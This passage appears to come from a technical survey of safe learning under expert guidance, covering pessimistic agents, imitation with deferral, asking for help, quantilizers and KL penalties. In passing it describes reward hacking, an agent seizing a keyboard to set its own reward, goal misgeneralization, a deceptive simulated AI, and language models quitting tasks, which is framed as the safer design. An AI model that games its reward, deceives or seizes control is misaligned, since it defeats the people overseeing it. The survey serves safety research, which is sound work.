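This follows from the result about matching the expert. In the long run, the agent's discounted reward from every step has to be close to 0.75 or better, including steps when it chooses tails. With a discount factor of 0.9, a sequence that starts with tails and then alternates is worth only 0.737, because the lower rewards come first. To make up the difference, the agent has to choose heads more often than tails.

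The proof guarantees only a small margin. For a discount factor of 0.9, it means choosing heads on at least 51% of steps, which raises the average reward from 0.75 to about 0.755. If heads had the higher reward in all of an agent's plausible models, the agent would presumably choose heads every time, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

The example also shows a gap in the safety result. Suppose an observer is watching, and let E be the moment when the observer becomes 99% sure that the coin favours heads. An expert flipping a fair coin would probably never cause E, but with the agent in charge, E is certain to happen eventually. If β is high enough, the agent probably doesn't cause E itself, so the choice that finally convinces the observer is probably the expert's. The theorem limits only the agent's own actions, so it would also allow an agent to create a situation in which an ordinary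 action by the expert sets off a disaster. However, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent probably has nothing to gain from causing an unprecedented event, since its worst-case value afterwards would be 0.

### What pessimism costs

The proof does not depend on E being bad. A doomed copy exists for the first crossing of any bridge, sound or rotten, and for the first cure of a disease as well as the first release of a poison. The agent avoids all of these until the expert has done them first.

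One corollary shows a limit on how far the agent can improve on the expert. Let E be the event that somebody takes an action which the expert has no chance of taking. The expert never causes E, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes it first, so E probably never happens. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent takes only actions the expert might take approaches 1. The agent can improve on the coin-flipping expert because that expert chooses heads half the time. But if a driver has never looked at a map and never takes route B, the robot stays on A even if the bridge is sound.

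Cohen and Hutter argue informally that their agent would still outperform people at most tasks. People often miss patterns in what they observe, and an agent with β at 0.99 should be able to exploit a pattern if it is at least 99% sure the pattern is real. This is plausible for β at 0.99, but if a doomed copy has a prior probability of one in a million, the safety bound guarantees nothing until 1 − β is below one in a million. An agent that pessimistic would need far stronger evidence before it relied on a pattern, and nobody has shown how much of its advantage over people would remain.

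The results about performance and deferral also set no time limits. The theorem guarantees that the agent eventually catches up with the expert, but not how soon. The safety bound is better in this respect because it covers every step the agent takes, including the first.

No computer could run the agent with a rich set of models. The paper's approximate algorithm plans by going through every possible future up to some horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10<sup>414</sup> futures. A shorter list of models would make the calculations easier, but the theorems require the true world to be on the list, and a list that leaves it out may well leave out the doomed copies too.

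### When the reward is uncertain

Pessimism may also help an agent that is unsure what its reward depends on. Suppose an operator types in the agent's reward each evening. The agent might model the reward as whatever number somebody types, or as how satisfied the operator is. Seizing the keyboard would earn a high reward under the first model but a low one under the second, so a pessimistic agent that keeps both models leaves the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter offer this as an informal argument and don't claim to have settled the matter.

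Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, turn a similar idea into a practical method. Their learner knows how the world works but not what the rewards are. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the expert's policy comes within ε of the best possible total. If **f**(π) is the list of expected feature totals for a policy π, the reward weights w that fit the expert are

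$$W=\big\{\,w:\; w\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi_E)\;\ge\; w\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every policy } \pi\,\big\},$$

and the learner looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w\in W}\; w\cdot\mathbf{f}(\pi).$$

In the paper's example, the expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one candidate reward and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. With ε at 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice, because the expert would lose at most 20 by taking the top route. A learner that tried to match the expert under every reward would also have to take the top route. The pessimistic learner takes the bottom route, which is sure to earn 90.

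The learner can depart from the expert here only because the designers allow that the expert may be suboptimal. If they set ε to 0, the only rewards left would be those under which the top route earns at least 90, and the learner would have no reason to leave that route. A larger ε gives the learner more freedom but also leaves more rewards to guard against. For an expert who is safe but far from optimal, ε would have to be so large that the demonstrations ruled out very few rewards.

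Huang and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks policies and an adversary picks reward weights from W. One of their algorithms solves the game exactly but is slow. The other works in rounds. In each round, the learner finds the best policy against the adversary's past choices, and the adversary finds the worst weights for the learner's past policies, both with some random noise. The final policy is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on how far the mixture's worst case can be from the best achievable worst case.

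In the first experiment, an expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain. The pessimistic learner then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that included a fifth type. It avoided the new terrain completely, and otherwise preferred the same types as the expert. A baseline learner, with the correct rewards for the four known types and a random one for the fifth, did not avoid the new terrain. When moves sometimes went astray, the pessimistic learner kept further away from the new terrain.

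The second experiment added two unexplained blocks, a blue one to the left of the centre and a yellow one to the right, to the task of balancing a pole on a cart. One expert had practised with only the blue block and stayed to the right. A learner that studied this expert avoided both blocks and kept to a narrow strip near the centre. When Huang and colleagues added a second expert, who had practised with only the yellow block and moved towards it, the learner ranged further to the right.

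The learner would have avoided the new terrain even if it had been the best on the grid. The yellow block shows that the learner can recover some of what it loses this way by finding another expert who has been there.

### Pessimism about the expert

Cohen and colleagues apply pessimism to a learner that only imitates, the one that took over from a simulated travel agent. Its uncertainty is about what the expert would do, rather than how the world works.

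The imitator keeps a probability for each model of the expert. It ranks the models and takes a model seriously if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the models above it, where α is a small number. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives:

$$\pi_I(a)\;=\;\min_{\pi'\in\Pi^{\alpha}}\pi'(a).$$

Where the models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the expert with the remaining probability. Suppose the driver takes route B on 5% of days in one model and never takes it in another. The imitator then takes A on 95% of days, never takes B, and asks on the other 5%. Once it sees the driver take B, it rules out the second model and takes B on 5% of days itself. If the bridge on B is sound, the imitator then earns no more than the driver, whereas Kosoy's learner would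 take B every day.

In the travel agency, the models that the imitator considered plausible after 1,000 steps gave one recommendation probabilities between 11% and 44%. The imitator therefore made that recommendation unaided only 11% of the time.

### A trap that the expert enters once in a billion times

One of the imitation paper's authors asked Kosoy whether her method limits the learner's chance of falling into a trap when the expert has a one-in-a-billion chance of falling in. She answered that it doesn't. One in a billion is still a positive probability, so if the learner's current hypothesis recommends the action, the learner may take it every day without asking. Her published theorem excludes this case because it assumes an ε-sane expert, who never enters a trap.

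Kosoy added that she could extend the result to experts with a tiny chance of unsafe actions, provided this chance is far below ε, the minimum probability of an optimal action. But the designers would have to know both numbers. With the imitator, they only need to guess the starting probability of the true expert model, so that they can set α well below it. Kosoy attributed the difference to the two methods' aims, since a learner meant to outperform its expert needs stronger assumptions.

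In the simplest case, the expert enters a trap with probability at most p on any step. If the true model of the expert is among the models the imitator is considering, the imitator's own chance is also at most p, because it uses the lowest estimate among those models. If the imitator has probability θ of asking the expert to act, this adds at most θp, so the total is at most (1 + θ)p, which is never more than 2p. With p at one in a billion, the chance of entering the trap within a million steps is at most 0.2%, compared with up to 0.1% for the expert alone.

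Some disasters build up over many harmless steps, and small differences between the imitator and the expert can add up along the way. Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for these cases. As an event's probability under the expert tends to zero, so does the upper bound on its probability under the imitator. They argue that such a guarantee matters most for the rarest events, because people keep the probability of devastating events well below 1%. A rise from one in a billion to 1% would be far worse than a rise from 1% to 2%.

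However, the general bound is extremely loose. Even with two actions and impossibly favourable values for α and the prior, the formula for a one-in-a-billion event gives a number above 1 after 100 steps, which places no limit on the event's probability. The event would have to be rarer than about one in 10<sup>39</sup> for the bound to be useful. The authors expect that better proofs could tighten their bounds considerably.

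Neither guarantee holds if the imitator stops considering the true model. The chance that this ever happens is at most α divided by the true model's starting probability. If α is a thousand times smaller than that probability, the chance could be as high as 0.1%, which is much larger than one in a billion. A lower α makes the imitator safer but also makes it ask the expert for help more often.

### How often the imitator has to ask

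The probability of asking, θ<sub>t</sub>, fades over time. If |𝒜| is the number of actions and w the starting probability of the true expert model, Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big]\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

Since the sum is finite, the imitator asks less and less often, although it may never stop. For the travel agency, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> if all the expert models start out equally likely. The actual number of requests was in the hundreds, but that was with only half a million models.

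A critic commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, described a case in which the number of requests is large. Suppose there are 1,000 models of the expert, and only one is right. Each of the others predicts the expert correctly except on one decision, a different one for each model, where it predicts a catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell which model is right, so it has to ask about every decision. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining models, ten answers would be enough. For a realistic model of a person, the critic thought the starting probability might be so low that no expert could answer all the questions.

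The author who replied agreed that the worst case is at least this bad, but thought it very unlikely in practice. Most wrong models would make ordinary mistakes early on, and a few answers would eliminate them. After that, the number of requests would depend on the ratio of the probability of the deliberately misleading models to that of the true one. The author expected this ratio to be manageable, because a misleading model has to include both a way to predict the expert and a rule for when to deviate, which should make it more complicated than the true model. The critic replied that a misleading model might contain a shorter description of the expert. If that description were 100 bits shorter than the true model, there could be around 2<sup>100</sup> misleading models at least as simple as the true one, and the expert would face far too many questions.

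## Acting safely in situations never seen before

When Kosoy's learner or the pessimistic agent isn't sure about an action, it can leave the choice to the expert. But a car's camera never records exactly the same picture twice, so a learner that drives the car and asks for help in every new state would ask at every step. To become independent, the learner has to apply what the expert did in one situation to similar ones.

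### Local generalisation

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the assumption that allows this *local generalisation*. If the expert shows that an action is safe in one situation, it is probably safe in similar situations too. They describe each situation by n numbers, so that similarity becomes a distance. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe on a step when the learner takes action a in situation s. For any two situations s and s′, they assume that

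$$\big|\,\mu(s,\pi_E(s))-\mu(s,\pi_E(s'))\,\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

The left-hand side compares the risk in situation s of taking the expert's action for s with the risk of taking the expert's action for s′. If L is 1 and the two situations are 0.001 apart, taking the action for s′ instead adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

If the danger of each action changes only gradually from one situation to the next, a perfectly safe expert meets this condition even when they are bad at the task. An action that carries no risk at s′ carries very little at a nearby s.

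In a later paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size in millimetres would describe the spots badly, and a better description would place them far apart. The learner only has to calculate how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about. It doesn't need to know L or have the full description.

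### Small risks over many steps

A learner survives a job only if it survives every step, so Plaut and colleagues multiply together its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A learner with a 99.9% chance per step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. A 99% chance of surviving 10,000 steps requires a risk of only about one in a million per step.

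The usual aim of learning theory, an average loss that tends to zero, is therefore too weak. Suppose the risk per step is 1/√T in a job of T steps. This falls from 1% in a job of 10,000 steps to 0.1% in a job of a million. But the risks add up to √T, which rises from 100 to 1,000, so the learner is practically certain to fail in both jobs. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total regret to tend to zero as jobs get longer, where regret is the expert's chance of surviving the whole job minus the learner's:

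$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(s_t,\pi_E(s_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(s_t,a_t).$$

The learner never observes these probabilities, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't find out how likely a crash was. The learner has to learn about danger entirely from the expert's actions. If the expert would almost certainly fail, low regret doesn't show that the learner is safe. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications need an expert who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application if no such expert exists.

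### Why local generalisation is not enough

Suppose the situation is a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random on each of a million steps, and the learner asks at most 1,000 questions. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions is always safe. The other action is also safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. This satisfies local generalisation with L = 1.

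The expert knows the safe action everywhere and is certain to survive. The learner's questions cover at most 1,000 sections, and it has to guess in the other 9,000 because the answers contain no information about them. It therefore takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

With a million sections, each wrong action would carry so little risk that a learner could guess on every step and still survive with probability about 88%. The difficult cases have many more sections than questions but far fewer sections than steps.

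Plaut and colleagues prove that if a learner's rate of asking tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1 as the job gets longer. In the worst case, a learner on a long enough job is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the expert would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the learner knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance. To avoid this, the learner must keep asking on some fixed share of steps forever.

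### A learner that asks less and less

The expert in this example follows 10,000 unrelated coin tosses, but most real experts are more predictable. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the expert's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to be learned if mistakes were harmless. They measure simplicity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class allows every combination of actions. Policies of the form "brake if the car ahead is closer than x metres, otherwise don't" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy brakes at 30 metres but not at 20. The coin-toss policies have a VC dimension of 10,000.

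If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be spread out, so that no tiny region is too likely. An adversary can choose the situations if the *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of simplicity, is finite.

The learner works as follows:

1. Give equal weight to each policy in a finite list that approximates the class.
2. On each step, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
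3. Find the most similar past situation in which the expert, when asked, took that same action. If it is further away than a set threshold, ask the expert and do what they do.
4. Otherwise, take the recommended action.
5. On some steps chosen at random, ask the expert anyway, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.

The weights limit how often the learner takes a different action from the expert. The distance check limits the cost each time, because the added risk is at most L times the threshold. With n numbers per situation and VC dimension d, the bounds are

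$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]=O\Big(\tfrac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{questions}]=O\Big(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\big(\tfrac{d}{\sigma}\log T+D^{\,n}\big)\Big).$$

Here σ measures how evenly the situations are spread, with 1 for a uniform distribution, and D is the largest distance between any two situations. If D stays bounded, the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both tend to zero. As with Kosoy's discount factor, the designers choose the settings for a given job length.

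Without local generalisation, a simple class of policies does not guarantee safety. Suppose the expert swerves in one of the road's 10,000 sections and drives straight in the rest, and departing from the expert's choice is always fatal. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of only 1. But a learner with 1,000 questions has at most a 10% chance of asking about the section where the expert swerves, and it will pass through that section about 100 times in a million steps.

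### From survival to reward

A learner can stay safe without being useful, like a delivery robot that never leaves the depot. Plaut and colleagues' *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the method to learners that should also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. It defines the learner's regret as the expert's total reward minus the learner's, on separate runs from the same starting point. If the learner drives into a river where the expert would have stayed on the road, its regret includes all the reward it can no longer earn. Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee for the pessimistic agent does not count this loss.

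The proof turns an algorithm for an easy problem into one for a hard problem by three *reductions*:

1. *Fewer answers.* Start with an algorithm that learns the expert's action on every step. Show it the answer on only k of the T steps, on average, chosen at random. The bound on its number of mistakes grows by a factor of T/k.
2. *Cheaper mistakes.* Add the distance check, with threshold ε. Each mistake then adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe.
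3. *Survival to reward.* Prove that any algorithm with a low enough total risk of catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the expert. The algorithm itself stays the same.

Suppose each state is a single number between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the learner knows that the expert follows one of 16 policies, each of which chooses between two actions. If the expert answered on every step, the learner could make at most four mistakes by following the majority of the remaining policies, because each mistake would rule out at least half of them. For a job of 100 million steps, the theorem's settings are a million random questions and a threshold of 0.0001. The learner then gets an answer on one step in 100, so the bound rises to 400 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total is at most 0.04.

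The last reduction works because the learner has to avoid catastrophe under every definition that satisfies local generalisation, including definitions that count missing a good state as a catastrophe. The robot that never leaves the depot fails under one of those, so it isn't a counterexample. The learner can avoid catastrophe under all these definitions at once because it never sees rewards or risks, so its behaviour doesn't depend on which definition applies.

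A single wrong step can put the learner in a worse state for the rest of the job, and so cost up to T in reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A total risk of 0.04 therefore becomes an average loss of about 0.04 per step. In general, the regret is at most on the order of

$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d\log T+\tfrac1\sigma\Big),$$

and the number of questions grows with the same power of T. Both are sublinear, but only barely when n is large. Ignoring the logarithm, the table shows how much longer a job has to be to halve the bounds on the average regret and the rate of asking.

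| Numbers describing each state (n) | Increase in job length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times |
| 2 | 64 times |
| 10 | 4.2 million times |
| 100 | About 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> times |

The reason is that the number of questions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 regret bound for environments where every mistake is recoverable has the same exponent, so danger doesn't seem to be the cause. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded demonstrations could remove much of the need for questions. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because the list of policies takes a lot of computation to produce.

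### Matching the expert rather than the best policy

The expert in both papers may be suboptimal, and the learner is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as that expert. A robot that copies a driver who takes route A therefore has no regret relative to that driver, even if the bridge is sound.

The learner also can't combine the expert's better choices. Suppose the driver takes route B on Fridays and A on other days, and the bridge is always sound. The robot learns the same timetable and earns a reward of about 0.64 a day. It never observes rewards, so it doesn't know that B is better and has no reason to cross the bridge on Mondays. Even if it knew, the distance check would make it ask the driver before crossing on a Monday, unless its measure of similarity treated Mondays like Fridays. When asked, the driver would take A.

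Kosoy's learner can reach 0.9 a day, but only if the expert has some chance of taking an optimal action in every state. Plaut and colleagues instead assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that copying the expert's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states as the expert's action in the current state. The second condition rules out some safe experts. For example, a driver who switches between two safe routes for no visible reason violates it, because the routes lead to different places.

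The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* is compared with the best of several mentors, which is a more ambitious benchmark. If one driver crosses the bridge and another never does, the agent eventually does at least about as well as the better driver on almost all steps. The expected number of exceptions in the first T steps grows only slightly faster than T<sup>2/3</sup>, regardless of how many numbers describe a state. But the agent needs a prior that includes the true environment, and its performance guarantee, like Cohen and Hutter's, doesn't account for past disasters.

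### When the measure of similarity is wrong

Both guarantees from Plaut and colleagues depend on the learner measuring the distance between situations perfectly. Suppose a car's description of the road leaves out temperature. A wet bend and an icy one then look almost identical, and the car takes the icy bend at the speed the expert used on the wet one, without asking for help. Even a measure that is usually right may not be good enough. If the car meets 1,000 icy bends, mistakes 1% of them for familiar ones and has a 50% chance of crashing on each of those, its chance of avoiding a crash is about 0.1%.

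A measure can also be too sensitive. A car that treats every new cloud formation as unfamiliar will be safe, but will never stop asking for help. Describing each state in more detail might help guard against omissions, but every added number raises n and makes the bounds worse. Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they describe as a major open problem.

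### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. Many agents ran past the coin to the end of the level, because they had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

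*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested whether such an agent would do better if it could ask for help. The expert was a second program that had been trained with the coin in random places, and it chose the action whenever the agent asked. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

Five of the methods made the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take. All five improved its results, with no significant difference between them. But the agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin.

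Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which scores each observation by its distance from the centre of those seen in training, much like the distance check in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm. Using the detector to decide when to ask for help worked better than using the agent's own uncertainty, especially when the detector used the agent's internal representation of the screen instead of the raw image. But asking equally often at random did about as well as the detector and clearly better than the methods based on uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because they came earlier in the level. Random asking would protect poorly against a single fatal choice, since an agent that asks on 10% of steps would face that choice alone 90% of the time.

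To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers on the test levels themselves to decide when to hand over. Both did better than the expert alone.

| What the controller could see | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The controller that saw the screen learned to ask about the coin, while the other controller asked mainly near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin, because during training the agent could succeed without detecting it. A measure of similarity built on that representation would classify a level with a misplaced coin as familiar.

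### Other tests of when to ask

Tests beyond CoinRun have also found no reliable method for deciding when to ask the expert for help. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agents had mastered easier versions of the tasks but had never worked with the expert before the test. No method came first in more than three environments, and in several, asking at random at a well-chosen frequency beat more sophisticated methods.

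The agent's confidence in its actions was a significantly better signal than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, the reverse of the result in CoinRun. Danesh and colleagues also trained controllers with access to the expert and the test tasks, and these did substantially better than the existing methods in 10 environments. So controllers could often learn when to ask for help, but the existing methods, which had to work without this access, didn't. All the experts were programs, and human experts may be less consistent.

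*When to ASK* (2026) replaces the expert with a language model, which the learner consults when uncertain. This could make questions much easier to ask, but the guarantees above would then be only as reliable as the language model's safety record.

### Stopping when nobody can answer

If no expert is available, a learner may still have the option of doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can either follow an existing policy, with possibly unlimited losses, or abstain for a reward of 0. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate with distance from that situation. The learner can therefore try the policy a little further out without risking a very large loss. If situations come from a fixed distribution, the learner's regret is sublinear, although the bound again gets exponentially worse with the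 number of dimensions. If every situation is far from the familiar one, the learner can't explore safely and does best to abstain every time.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar option on 12 language models that used simulated tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions for the 144 tasks left out important details. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

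The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety before | Safety after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 |

Bonagiri and colleagues chose tasks in which quitting was often sensible and used another language model to do the scoring, so quitting could have greater downsides in everyday use. Quitting also has to be safe in itself. A model can leave a bank transfer unfinished, but a self-driving car can't simply stop driving on a motorway.

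## Limited optimisation around the expert's usual behaviour

Kosoy's learner may frequently take actions that the expert takes only rarely, which is safe only if the expert never enters a trap. Real experts sometimes make dangerous mistakes, so in other methods, the less often the expert takes an action, the less often the learner may take it.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a simple method of this kind, the *quantilizer*, in 2016. It needs a *base distribution* D, which gives the probability that the expert takes each action, and an estimate of each action's value, which may be wrong. The learner then works as follows:

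1. Rank the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest.
2. Go down the list until the combined probability of the actions under D reaches a chosen fraction q. If the last action takes the total past q, count only part of its probability.
3. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted.

With q = 1 the learner imitates the expert. As q approaches zero, it always takes the best-looking action that the expert might take. Suppose the driver takes the sound route B on 5% of days and A on the rest. A robot with q = 0.1 chooses from the top tenth of the driver's behaviour, which is half B and half A. It therefore takes B on half of days on average and earns 0.75 a day, compared with the driver's 0.615. With q = 0.05 it takes B every day.

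As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes, a quantilizer's probability of taking any action, Q<sub>q</sub>(a), is at most D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a causes, and harm is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c]=\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

If the expert's expected harm is 0.001 per decision, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of at most 0.01. In the worst case, all the harm comes from actions in the top tenth. The limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful and the value estimates are completely wrong. A learner that maximises estimated value has no such limit. Suppose one action always causes a harm of 1, and the expert takes it once in 1,000 decisions. If that action has the highest estimated value, the maximiser takes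 it every time and has an expected harm of 1.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system told to reduce cancer rates, which it could do by making people die of something else first. A maximiser might do this if its designers had specified the goal badly, but a quantilizer based on human behaviour probably wouldn't, because people almost never try it. For the same reason, the quantilizer would be unlikely to hand the job to a maximiser.

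Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets more estimated value while keeping the same guarantee. A learner that raised some action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q would break the guarantee if all the hidden harm came from that action.

### One decision or many

The factor of 1/q applies to each choice the quantilizer makes. If a learner with q = 0.1 quantilizes separately at each of three steps, a sequence of three actions can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it is under the expert. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each of which the expert takes 10% of the time. The expert causes the disaster in 0.1% of runs, but the quantilizer causes it in every run if each of the three actions looks best at its step.

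The learner can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single actions, but it then improves much less on the expert. In an earlier example, the expert had a 10% chance of taking the best turn at each of ten junctions, so it averaged one good turn per trip. A robot that quantilizes at each junction with q = 0.1 makes all ten good turns, but it could cause up to ten billion times as much harm as the expert. If it instead quantilizes over whole trips, ranked by their number of good turns, it could cause at most ten times as much harm, but the top tenth of the expert's trips average only about 2.8 good turns.

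The simplest way to build an approximate quantilizer is *best-of-N* sampling, which means training a model to imitate people, sampling N actions from it and taking the one with the highest estimated value. The learner can only take an action that was sampled, so no action becomes more than N times as likely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this doesn't gain much over the underlying model. The computation needed grows in proportion to N, but the amount of optimisation grows only with its logarithm. Rarer samples can also be both more capable and more dangerous. For example, a model asked for the work of an exceptional biologist might, in an unlikely sample, play a deceptive AI system pretending to be one. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't based on human behaviour, not safer than the model they sample from. This is fair, but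 it doesn't help a designer who needs more than the model can safely provide.

### When hidden effects can be good

The bound limits harm, but a quantilizer may still perform much worse than the expert overall if the value estimates leave out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of the expert's actions bring a hidden benefit of a million and the other half a hidden loss of a million. The expert's hidden effects average zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might take only the actions that lose a million.

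Carey works out which strategy has the best worst-case performance under different assumptions. If hidden benefits have an upper limit, the best strategy is a quantilizer. If hidden losses have a limit instead, either pure imitation or pure maximisation is better. If neither has a limit, only imitation guarantees anything.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading reward. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley but was rewarded for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. There were 901 demonstrations in total for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

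In all three tasks, a standard reinforcement learner earned a high score on the misleading reward and did badly at the real task. The quantilizers did better at the real task than it did, but one clearly outperformed plain imitation only on hopping. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. These tests measured how well the learners did what the designer wanted, and none included a danger that the demonstrators had to avoid.

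### The KL penalty

Developers of language models use a different limit. They first train a *base model* to predict human text, and then improve it by reinforcement learning on a reward that is itself learned from people's judgements. The learned reward is only an estimate, so they penalise the new policy π for departing from the base model π₀. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the aim as

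$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where U is the estimated reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* averages the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes its outputs, and its unit is the *nat*.

Because the KL divergence is logarithmic, a policy can make rare events common while the divergence stays small. Suppose the base model produces some kind of answer once in 1,000 times, and the new policy produces nothing else. The divergence is smallest when the new policy makes every answer of that kind exactly 1,000 times as likely, which gives ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Making a one-in-a-million event certain only doubles this, to 13.8 nats. The learner's objective improves if the change raises the estimated reward by more than β times the divergence.

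A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes its chosen actions ten times as likely as the expert does, which gives a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A learner limited only by that divergence can do much more harm. The table gives the highest probability that a rare event could reach under three limits, each just loose enough to allow this quantilizer. The second limit uses the chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure explained below.

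| Limit on the learner | Event with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 | Event with a base probability of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 2.3 nats | 43% | 20% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 9 | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| No action more than 10 times as likely | 1% | 0.001% |

One strength of the KL divergence is that it becomes infinite if the learner has any chance of taking an action that has exactly zero probability under the base model. A limit on the total probability the learner may move would be worse, because the learner could move a little onto an action that the expert never takes.

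Kwa and colleagues prove that even a KL divergence close to zero may not be enough if the errors in the estimated reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the base model's estimated reward exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t². A learner could raise the chance of an estimated reward above a million from one in a trillion to one in 10,000. This would add at least 100 to its average estimated reward, while its KL divergence from the base model would be less than 0.002 nats. The rest of the time it behaves like the base model, so if the huge estimated rewards are errors, it has not really improved. If the outputs with those rewards are also dangerous, they have become 100 million times as likely.

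If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward can grow without limit as designers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two reward models, using 30,000 random sequences of text and 16,000 written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But the researchers think the errors probably aren't independent of the true reward, and they warn that future reward models may have heavier tails. The experiments measured only the distribution of scores, not how harmful the outputs were.

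### Optimising against an imperfect copy

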